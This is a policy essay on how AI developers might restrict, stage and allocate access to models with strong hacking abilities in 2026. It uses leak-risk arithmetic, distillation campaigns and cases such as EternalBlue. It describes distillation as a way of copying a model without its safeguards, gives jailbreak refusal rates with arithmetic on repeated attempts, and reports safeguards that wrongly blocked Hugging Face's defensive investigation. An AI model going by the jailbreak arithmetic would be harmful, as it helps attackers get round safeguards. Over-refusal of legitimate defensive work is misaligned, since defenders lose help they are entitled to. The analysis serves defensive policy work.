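Microsoft released the fix for EternalBlue on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit with a large set of other tools, according to CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) reported that existing updates already protected computers against most of them, and that the March update alone covered four, including EternalBlue. But on 12 May, 59 days after the fix came out, criminals used EternalBlue to spread the ransomware WannaCry. It struck more than 200,000 computers, according to Time, including some in British hospitals. Attackers used EternalBlue again that June in the NotPetya attack.

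Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of the NSA's EternalBlue exploit to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft slams NSA for WannaCry ransomware* (2017). The comparison conveys the danger but leaves out copying. A military can detect a missile theft by counting its remaining stock, and the thief can fire each missile only once. The NSA still had EternalBlue after the theft, and one copy was enough for hundreds of thousands of attacks.

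Symantec's *Buckeye* found that an espionage group had used tools from the Equation Group, a hacking operation that researchers link to the NSA, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leak. Symantec doesn't know how the group got them. The group may have recorded an attack on a network and rebuilt the tools from the traffic, a possibility described in CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers found and repurposed elite NSA-linked tools*. If so, the tools leaked through use rather than theft. An exploit written by an AI model could leak the same way, although watching the exploit at work would reveal nothing about the model's weights.

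### Training an imitation

Attackers can also use a model's outputs to build a model of their own. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the strong model to grade the weaker model's attempts, then train on the grades. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. But a rival can do it without permission, and Anthropic warns that the resulting model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

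In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges with its models: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The main targets were reasoning, the use of software tools, and coding. Anthropic did not list security work among them, though finding flaws draws on all three skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

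Anthropic is making these accusations against its competitors, and it also cites them in support of the export controls it favours. None of the three competitors had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Fortune (2026) noted a dispute over the line between illicit distillation and normal industry practice. The campaigns are reasonably good evidence that people attempt imitation on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much skill an imitator gains.

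Closing an imitator's accounts stops it from collecting more answers, but the developer can't recall the answers already collected or the model trained on them. Distillation is therefore as permanent as a theft of weights, though it is slower and the copy is usually worse. It also takes a lot of traffic, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Anthropic looks for large numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at a narrow skill. But a defender who scans thousands of open-source projects for the same kinds of flaw would produce a similar pattern, so honest use may be harder to tell from imitation in a security programme.

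### A calculation of the risk

A calculation shows how the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how often recipients leak.

Suppose that n recipients each hold something that nobody can take back once it leaks, such as a copy of the weights. Each leaks at a rate of λ (lambda) per month, independently of the others. Attackers get an equal capability anyway after T months, for example because a rival releases one. If λ is 0.5%, a recipient has a 99.5% chance of getting through a month without a leak. Ten recipients over four months make 40 such chances to fail, and they get through all of them with a probability of about 82%. In general, the chance of at least one leak by month T is

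1 − e^(−nλT)

The head start ends at the first leak or at month T, whichever comes sooner. Its average length is the sum, over every moment up to T, of the chance that nobody has leaked yet, which works out as

(1 − e^(−nλT)) / (nλ)

The table uses λ = 0.5% and T = 4. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and four months is within that range. The last two columns show what happens when the developer admits one more recipient.

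| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Expected head start | Leak chance added by one more | Head start lost to one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 3.6 months | 1.6 points | 25 hours |
| 50 | 63% | 2.5 months | 0.7 points | 15 hours |
| 200 | 98% | 1.0 month | 0.04 points | 3 hours |

Each additional recipient adds less risk than the one before, because attackers need only one copy. With 200 recipients, somebody will almost certainly leak one, so a 201st adds little risk.

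The results depend heavily on λ, the monthly leak rate per recipient. If the rate is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, 200 recipients have a 33% chance of a leak and an expected head start of 3.3 months, which is nearly as good as ten recipients at the higher rate. We can't tell from history which rate is closer to the truth. At 0.5% a month, a single holder has about a 26% chance of leaking within five years. The NSA kept EternalBlue for longer than that and lost it, which is compatible with 0.5% and with a much higher rate.

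### Why a middling group can be the worst choice

To decide how many recipients to admit, a developer also has to estimate the value of their work. Suppose ten applicants make software that runs nearly everywhere, and giving each of them access is worth 10 units. Giving access to any other applicant is worth 1 unit. A leak does either 200 or 300 units of harm. The next table shows the value of the recipients' work minus the expected harm from a leak.

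| Recipients | Value of their work | Net value if a leak costs 200 | Net value if a leak costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 46 |
| 50 | 140 | 14 | −50 |
| 200 | 290 | 94 | −5 |

The developer does best to admit all 200 applicants if a leak would do 200 units of harm, but only the ten most valuable if it would do 300. Admitting 50 is the worst of the three choices in both cases, and with these values it would not be the best at any level of harm. A developer that goes from ten recipients to 50 takes on most of the risk that comes with 200 but gets only a small part of the extra benefit.

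A medium-sized group can still be the best choice if the value of each additional applicant falls faster than the risk that applicant adds. At the rates used here, the added risk halves with every 35 recipients. Value could quite plausibly fall faster than that in a programme that admits the most useful applicants first and soon runs out of them. If λ is only 0.05%, the added risk takes about 350 recipients to halve, so a developer with a few dozen recipients could treat it as constant and keep admitting people as long as the value of their work exceeded it.

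The table also assigns a leak the same harm whenever it happens. A leak in the fourth month, after recipients have fixed many of the flaws that the model can find, should do less harm than one in the first week. This difference grows with the number of recipients and the speed at which they work, so the case for a wide group is somewhat stronger than the table shows.

### How hosted access changes the assumptions

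The calculation assumes that recipients leak independently, that they are equally likely to leak, and that a leak is permanent. All three assumptions are questionable even when recipients hold the weights, and hosted access changes each of them.

Recipients often depend on the same suppliers. If 50 of them log in through one company, a break-in there could expose them all. Because of shared weaknesses like this, the calculation overestimates the number of separate leaks. At the extreme, if each recipient still leaks at 0.5% a month but all 50 always leak together, the chance of a leak within four months is 2% rather than 63%. But attackers choose their targets, and they may try every name on a published list of recipients and get in through the weakest. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that a restricted model is a high-value target, and each recipient in a very small group is probably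 worth more of a thief's effort. If so, λ is higher for ten recipients than for 200, and small groups are less safe than the table suggests.

Someone may still steal the weights of a hosted model from the developer, a cloud provider or a contractor. This is the worst kind of leak, but the risk hardly depends on the number of recipients. If the risk were 2% a month, the chance of losing the weights within four months would be about 8%, whether the programme had ten recipients or 200. The number of recipients does affect the risk of leaks through accounts and outputs.

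Recipients also differ greatly in how well they protect what they receive. Suppose 49 recipients leak at 0.1% a month and one careless recipient leaks at 10%. The chance of a leak within four months is 45%, or 18% without the careless recipient. In this example, excluding the careless recipient reduces the risk more than excluding dozens of the others. A developer that hands out the weights can only admit or reject such an applicant, but one that hosts the model can also offer a more limited service, such as the scans and suggested patches that Anthropic provides through Claude Security.

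The assumption that matters most is that leaks are permanent. Suppose that 200 recipients with hosted access each lose control of an account at the same 0.5% a month, and that the developer closes each stolen account after a week. Attackers would have working access for about 0.8 months out of the four, leaving defenders 3.2 months in which attackers have none. That falls to about 1.7 months if the developer takes a month to close each account, and to only 1.0 if the leaks are permanent. Faster detection can therefore give defenders as much time as a large cut in the number of recipients, without the developer having to turn anyone away.

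A week may be optimistic. Fortra reports that it now takes down unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, on average, less than a week after detecting them in the United States and less than two weeks after detecting them worldwide. A developer can disable an account on its own system much faster than Fortra can persuade a hosting company to act. But the Buckeye case suggests that discovering the leak may be the slow part. Even a short intrusion can do lasting damage, because an attacker who has the model for a week may build a stock of exploits that stay useful for months, as EternalBlue did.

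### The case against withholding

If one more copy costs almost nothing to provide, the developer should arguably share by default and have to justify each refusal. A refused defender certainly loses something, while the leak that the refusal is meant to prevent may never happen. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a letter on open-weight models, writing that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". Some signatories sell models or chips and would profit from wider use, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

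Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, ran into the problem that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. According to CBS News, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The NSA's secrecy about the flaw behind EternalBlue hindered defenders on a larger scale. Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, points out that many national security and critical infrastructure systems contained the flaw while the agency kept it secret. The NSA withheld a single flaw in order to use it, which is a worse reason than a developer's fear of misuse, but in both cases people went without something they might have used to protect themselves.

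The leak calculation partly supports this argument. If ten recipients have the model and an eleventh is admitted, the eleventh gains about 3.6 months of head start, while the other ten lose about 25 hours each, or about 11 days in total. Even with 200 existing recipients, a newcomer gains slightly more time than all the others lose together. So if an applicant is honest and about as useful as the rest, a developer can't justify a refusal by citing the interests of existing recipients.

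People outside the programme have no head start, and if the model leaks they face better-equipped attackers sooner. Twenty-five hours is a small loss for any one organisation, but millions of organisations would share it. If the applicant maintains software that they all use, they get something in return, because its fixes will reach them too. If it protects only its own network, they bear part of the risk and see little of the benefit. This is a reason to ask more of a bank that wants to test its internal systems than of a volunteer who maintains an encryption library, even if the bank is better at keeping secrets.

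An applicant may also gain less from access than the argument for sharing implies. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt observe that many defenders, especially in critical infrastructure, lack the expertise and money to turn a model into better security. A utility that has nobody to run the model loses little if it is refused, at least until it finds help. The argument for sharing is strongest for capable defenders who would work on widely used software through hosted access, because they can contribute a good deal and most of what they could leak can be revoked or fixed.

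## Whether to hold a model back, and for how long

The leak calculation was based on the assumptions that the model was dangerous enough to withhold and that attackers would have an equally capable one within four months. A developer has to estimate whether its model is that dangerous and how soon attackers will match it before it can decide anything else about access.

### Three approaches

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, recall that they coined the term "differential access" in a report the year before. By it they mean shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Their 2025 report sets out three approaches, from the loosest to the strictest:

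- **Promote access.** The developer makes the model as widely available as it can, perhaps by publishing the weights, and may help defenders adopt it with money or early trials. This suits capabilities that add little to what attackers can already do.
- **Manage access.** The developer checks identities and sets up tiers. The most trusted defenders get a model with few safeguards, and the public gets one that blocks dual-use work. This suits capabilities of middling risk, but the checks take staff time and slow honest applicants down.
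- **Deny by default.** Only a handful of defenders get the model, under close monitoring, or the developer runs it for them as a service. This is for capabilities that would give a poorly funded gang the powers of a nation state, or that would find and exploit flaws so fast that coordinated disclosure stopped working.

Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access. Attackers may steal a restricted model or build their own, and defenders will be badly prepared if none of them has used anything like it.

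To choose among the three, a developer first measures what the model can do. The 2025 report uses a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-funded nation state). Levels 1 to 4 are a technical person with no security training, an apprentice, a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and an expert, and level 5 is a moderately funded nation state. The developer tests each kind of security work separately and goes by the highest score, so a model that scores 2 at one kind and 5 at another counts as a 5. Safeguards can then lower the effective level, so a developer may reasonably use two approaches for one model, denying access to the version without safeguards by default while promoting access to a version that blocks cyber work.

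The scale measures only what a model can do, but the harm from releasing it depends on what attackers could do without it. An expert-level model would help attackers a great deal if they had nothing comparable, but hardly at all if they could already download an equally capable one. The 2025 report allows for this by suggesting that developers promote access when open-weight models already match their own. So a developer needs to measure the best freely available model as well as its own new model.

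The three approaches also overlap. Ee and Kraprayoon treat Project Glasswing as managed access, although a closed list of about 50 organisations looks closer to denial by default.

### The evidence that developers acted on

AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). A model starts with a foothold inside the network and must carry out the 32 steps of an attack in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model gets up to 100 million tokens for each attempt.

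AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill since AISI began testing in 2023. GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of AISI's multistep attacks from beginning to end, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, one of these multistep attacks, according to a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The best two finished it in six and seven of ten attempts.

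The network is easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody is defending it, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI built in a working attack route. CAISI concludes that a model that completes the test can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody has given it access. Plenty of clinics and town councils probably have networks like that, but the result is much weaker evidence that a model could attack a bank.

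OpenAI uses two thresholds for a model's cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. It reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

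OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

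OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into exploits. Because those flaws may have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, used fewer tokens, and found and exploited two zero-days during the test. Experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user administrator privileges.

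That is strong evidence of skill, but the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI described results for two. The model gets full marks on the standard test, so its rating at the top of the scale depends on expert judgement. OpenAI was probably right to act in August, before it was sure. Holding a model back for a month needlessly delays public access by a month, but a developer that releases a model attackers can use can restrict it again only after they have used it.

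Outsiders can't fully check such claims while the developer keeps the model to itself. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* made this objection in April. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for its previous flagship. It had also reported that outside contractors' severity ratings agreed with the model's 89% of the time. But it had not reported how often the model flagged sound code as flawed, and a tool that raises thousands of false alarms still needs many skilled people to check them. The security company Aisle also reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This suggests the advance was less dramatic than the announcement implied, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it.

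The tests by AISI and CAISI answer part of the objection. Both institutes can test a restricted model without the public having it, and for the July assessment they ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off. Their results support the claim that attack skills jumped in April, but they don't measure false alarms. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) also compiles the published evidence on the model. But second-hand accounts of a model that few people can run are easy to garble. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI announced the model in November, one outlet reported that it had developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, while another reported that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 "potential issues".

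Some critics suspect that talk of danger is marketing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell does attract attention, which gives developers a motive to exaggerate, and OpenAI announced a restricted model soon after Anthropic did. That motive is a reason to rely on outside tests and give less weight to figures that only the developer has seen. It doesn't show that the danger is invented, since AISI has no product to sell.

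### How soon others will catch up

Defenders' head start ends when attackers first use a comparable capability. A comparable model from a rival company doesn't end it as long as the rival's safeguards hold. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and defenders still had time. The release of a comparable open-weight model is more worrying because its safeguards won't hold. Developers therefore watch how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

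Across all skills, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The lag seems to be somewhat longer on cyber tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

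In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. It gave GLM-5.2, released in June, 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

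The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI found that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, and TechInformed reported that Moonshot had since released the weights. So by the end of July, an attacker could download a model that sometimes took over a weak network by itself but was poor at writing serious exploits.

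More recent figures suggest a smaller gap on network attacks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that the testing company Vals ran models on two simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, while OpenAI's most advanced restricted cyber model completed 81%. This is a second-hand account of two tests, and the difference in scores doesn't directly show how many months the open model is behind. But it fits the pattern in CAISI's results, where the open model came closer on moving through a network than on writing exploits. A developer could therefore restrict exploit development for longer than other capabilities.

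Each of these lags measures how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models, and it is a guess that they will take as long to match the next one. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict when open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Anthropic's forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) allowed more time. The company expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Planning on the upper end of that range would be imprudent, because intelligence services may get such models sooner, by stealing them or building their own, and published benchmarks won't show when they have.

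### How soon defenders can fix what they find

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restriction to a quarantine, which provides time but not a cure. How much defenders benefit depends on how long they take to fix a flaw and install the fix, because a flaw they find just before attackers catch up will still be open when the attackers can exploit it.

For example, the first recipients of Mythos Preview got access on 7 April 2026. Suppose each flaw takes 120 days to deal with, which is the 90 days Project Zero allows a maker to produce a fix plus the 30 it allows users to install it. If attackers catch up after four months, on 7 August, only flaws found by 9 April are closed in time, so defenders have two days of fully useful searching. The next table repeats the calculation for slower attackers, and for defenders who need only 37 days (30 for the fix and a week to install it).

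| Attackers catch up | Last day to find a flaw if fixing takes 120 days | Last day to find a flaw if fixing takes 37 days |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 months (7 August 2026) | 9 April (2 days of searching) | 1 July (85 days) |
| After 7 months (7 November 2026) | 10 July (94 days) | 1 October (177 days) |
| After 12 months (7 April 2027) | 8 December (245 days) | 1 March (328 days) |

The useful time is the attackers' delay minus the time it takes to fix flaws and install the fixes. Cutting the fixing time from 120 days to 37 adds 83 days in every row, nearly as much as an extra three months of attackers' delay. A developer can do very little about when a Chinese laboratory publishes its next model, but it can help shorten fixing times by paying for engineers and credits or by holding back reports that maintainers have no time to read. A programme that spends its whole budget on finding flaws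 may gain more useful time by spending some of it on fixing them.

The same calculation applies to recipients who join late. Anthropic announced its second group on 2 June, 56 days after the first. If attackers take seven months to catch up and each fix takes 120 days, the first group has 94 useful days and the second has 38. If attackers take only four months, the second group starts after its last useful day, unless its fixes take much less than 120 days.

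The sum leaves out the value of fixing flaws found after the last useful day, though each fix still shortens the time for which attackers can use the flaw. But it also overstates how quickly flaws get fixed, because it assumes that somebody starts work on each one the day it is found. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that, as of October, the Mythos models had found more than 135,000 flaws and about 9,300 patches had been released.

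Events have roughly followed the middle row of the table. On 8 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Later that month, there was a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people in the field named "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. Some of the disclosures may also reflect defenders' work, since a disclosure often means that somebody found the flaw and reported it. Lambert thinks that the strain on emergency responders "seems like the system working".

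A developer should hold a model back until defenders finish their work with it or attackers get similar capabilities elsewhere, whichever happens first. Attackers seem more likely to get there first, and after that, holding the model back would deprive defenders of it without hindering attackers. The developer can't know the date in advance, but it can say what signs it will watch for.

### Two staged releases

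Anthropic restricted all of Mythos Preview, including its capabilities outside security. About 50 organisations had access in April, and Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries in June. Many of the new organisations were in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

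In the same June announcement, Anthropic made general release depend on "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's cyber skills, and said it knew of no developer that had yet built them. By 21 August it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with wide blocks on cyber work. Anthropic calls the safeguards on its generally available models conservative and says they block most cyber work. Help Net Security, however, quotes the company as allowing users to review code, patch known issues and search for flaws in source code they own. Since October, defenders who pass Anthropic's checks have been able to get Claude Mythos 5.1 in all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program.

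OpenAI took the opposite approach with Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model widely but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Customers of Daybreak Blue were to get access next. OpenAI followed the same pattern in November with GPT-6 Cyber. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, Riley describes the model as a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. OpenAI judges that it outperforms Astra at most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

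| | Mythos-class models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer restricted at first | The whole model | The strongest cyber functions |
| Who had the restricted part first | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | A small group of testers |
| When the public got the rest | Months after the first recipients | At about the same time as the testers |
| What mainly kept attackers out at first | The list of recipients | Refusals, filters and monitoring |

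Which approach is better depends mostly on how well the safeguards work. If they work, OpenAI's approach inconveniences the public much less, because a doctor or programmer who never wanted an exploit gets the model without waiting several months. If they fail, attackers get the capability on the day of release and defenders have no head start.

In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would be more likely than not to produce at least one answer. In practice the attempts aren't independent, one answer is rarely a whole attack, and OpenAI also relies on classifiers and on stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky. The calculation therefore doesn't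 show that Astra was unsafe to release, but refusals alone would not have been enough, so anyone judging such a release should ask about the other safeguards.

Anthropic's approach postpones dependence on safeguards by a few months. Once Anthropic released Fable 5, it too relied on safeguards to keep the public from using the model's cyber skills. The delay gave recipients time to work before the safeguards were needed.

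Both releases left some defenders worse off. Schneier on Security argued that 50 companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. Models do best on software that was common in their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and Anthropic's first partners mostly made such software. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems appear less in that data. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, but the engineers who might have done the same for the defence were not among the first partners. Anthropic partly addressed this in June, eight weeks into the head start, by expanding access to organisations in power, water and healthcare.

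*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the same drawback, since its limits would also stop some legitimate work on closing vulnerabilities. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complained in November that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. How far they are right depends on the task. In July, the restricted models were well ahead of Kimi K3 at exploit development, so researchers with access had a capability that attackers mostly lacked. Open-weight models have come much closer at attacks through a network, so the complaint is hard to rebut for that task.

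If a model is only slightly better than what is already available, a developer starting now could go straight to the arrangement both companies had reached by October, which combined a blocked public version with access tiers for defenders. The case for a closed first stage is strongest when a model is far ahead of everything else and its safeguards are new.

### Conditions for ending a restriction

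Neither company made commitments that the public could easily check. Anthropic did not say in its June post what test would show that safeguards were highly robust, or in its October post how much reduction in risk would be sufficient. OpenAI promised that Daybreak Blue would follow the first testers but gave no date. A developer could instead publish its conditions when it announces the restriction. The thresholds below are illustrations, and a developer running a real programme would need to justify its own.

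| What has happened | Example of a published test | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards work | Outside testers spend 1,000 hours on the public version and get no working exploit for an unknown flaw | Releases the model to everyone with cyber work blocked |
| Attackers have caught up | An open-weight model finishes The Last Ones in 5 of 10 attempts, or runs its own code on 10 of ExploitBench's 41 targets | Opens the function that the test measures to all verified defenders within a week |
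| Defenders have caught up | Three monthly scans of a fixed list of programs find no new critical flaw | Loosens the blocks for everyone, in steps |
| The model has leaked | Someone outside the programme has the weights, or has had working access for more than a week | Warns defenders and admits those next in line at once |
| Time has run out | Seven months have passed since the first recipients got access | Ends the restriction, or publishes its reasons and a new date |

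Any one of these conditions would be enough to trigger the step beside it. Only the safeguards condition justifies releasing a model to the public for the first time, because the others don't establish whether a stranger could misuse it.

Kimi K3 would not have met the condition on attackers catching up, because it finished one of ten network attempts and failed to run code on any of the 41 exploit targets. If a later model met the network half of the condition but not the exploit half, the developer would open up network testing and keep exploit development restricted. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the restriction doesn't even make attacks more expensive. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt on its simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others.

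Published tests become less useful over time. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, so its score can no longer be used to distinguish it from a better model. A laboratory could also train on the public tasks to trigger a rival's condition. It would be safer to let an institute such as AISI or CAISI choose new tasks of the same kind and keep them private. The condition on defenders catching up needs to cover a fixed list of programs, because new code appears every day and a condition that covered all software would never be met.

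When the time limit expires, the developer should probably have to explain why the model is still restricted, but not have to release it, since testers may have just broken the safeguards. This would still help outsiders test a suspicion they otherwise can't, that a developer is restricting a model because it lacks the machines to serve everyone. From outside, a shortage and a safety measure can look the same for months. A developer short of machines would ration tokens and have little reason to care who the customers were. Blocks that apply only to cyber work, as on Fable 5 and Astra, save few machines and so fit the safety explanation better. The first months of Mythos Preview, when nobody outside the list could use the model for anything, fit either explanation. If Anthropic had set a date in April, it would have had to say publicly which explanation was true.

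## Choosing the recipients

A developer that holds back a model still has to decide who gets early access. Someone has to check each applicant, and each new recipient adds some risk of a leak, so developers tend to admit recipients in batches and have to choose who goes first.

### Six criteria

Reach is the number of people who depend on the applicant's software, directly or through other products that contain it. A phone maker can count its users, but the maintainers of a small library usually can't, because companies can build free code into their products without telling anyone. Reach also covers everyone who installs the applicant's updates. As many as 18,000 organisations installed an update to SolarWinds' network management software in which attackers had hidden malicious code.

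The next criterion is how badly each of those people would suffer if the software failed. A hospital may have fewer patients than a game has players, but a software failure at the hospital can kill people. Recovery time also matters. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a power grid with good fail-safes may be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant or rail line could take days. Harm is also more likely where attackers are already active. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security firm Mandiant, which reported that the four most exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network. The makers of those devices therefore have a strong claim to early access.

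An applicant's ability to fix what it finds depends first on who controls the code. A browser maker can change its own code and send out an update. A hospital mostly runs other companies' software, so it can only install their patches, change its own settings or switch something off. A bounty hunter can only report a flaw and wait for someone else to fix it. The applicant also needs staff who can introduce a new tool without interrupting services and supervise its use. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that a regulated hospital or utility can't build that capacity quickly.

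An applicant's ability to keep access secure covers its accounts, devices and employees, and how it handles the model's findings. A team with excellent login security is still a danger if it leaves a list of unfixed flaws on a shared drive.

Evidence of an applicant's conduct includes its past vulnerability reports, any history of abuse and how it handled its own security incidents. A company that suffered a break-in, reported it and repaired the damage has arguably given better evidence of good conduct than one that merely says it has never had an incident. This criterion disadvantages newcomers, who may be honest but have a short record.

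The last criterion is what the applicant could do without the model. An allocator should count only the extra flaws that access would help to fix. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model. The comparison is rough because the two versions contained different flaws, but the earlier model would presumably have missed most of the 271. The same access may have added less for Google, a Project Glasswing launch partner that builds its own models for security work.

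Security and conduct probably work best as minimum standards, since no number of people protected makes up for giving the model to a criminal. An allocator can rank the applicants who meet them by multiplying three numbers: how many people each fix would protect, how much harm it would spare each of them, and how many extra fixes access would bring. Adding the scores is simpler, but an applicant with full marks on the first two could then come first even if it had nobody to write a patch, while multiplying would give it a score of zero.

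### Three types of defender and four schemes

The 2025 report that introduced differential access sorts defenders by criticality and maturity. Criticality combines reach and harm, while maturity combines how well an organisation protects itself with how readily it could adopt a new AI tool.

| Type | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, government cyber agencies | First |
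| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many power, water and transport operators | First, with extra help |
| Lower-criticality force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent researchers, bounty hunters, universities | Second |

Keystone defenders have the best claim to early access on most of the criteria, but not on how much they need help. They have the money and strong incentives to adopt AI tools, so they will eventually get them on the market. The case for giving them early access is that attackers may otherwise start using such tools first.

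The 2025 report's advice is harder to apply to low-maturity critical actors. It recommends giving advanced access only to organisations that meet baseline standards of security and competence, which many water companies would fail. Their control equipment may be decades old and cut off from outside networks, and few have staff who know AI. Prioritising them therefore often means giving the model to the companies that supply and protect them.

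A model that finds flaws in code may not be what these operators need most, either. The report examines five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure and finds that mistakes in settings were the main cause of all five. In three, the attackers exploited no major software vulnerability. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, for example, the attackers got in through a remote login that required only a password. A tool that lists every device on a network and flags bad settings might have helped more than one that writes exploits.

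Force multipliers strengthen other people's software. They are hard to supervise because there are so many of them and they work independently. HackerOne alone has over a million registered users, though most are probably inactive or hobbyists. According to the report, force multipliers are likely to be among the first to lose access if a model's capabilities jump.

The same report sketches four schemes, each for a different problem:

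| Scheme | What the developer provides | Who benefits | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Early access and higher usage limits, alongside government money and test sites | Many start-ups and established vendors that protect power companies and similar operators | Promote access |
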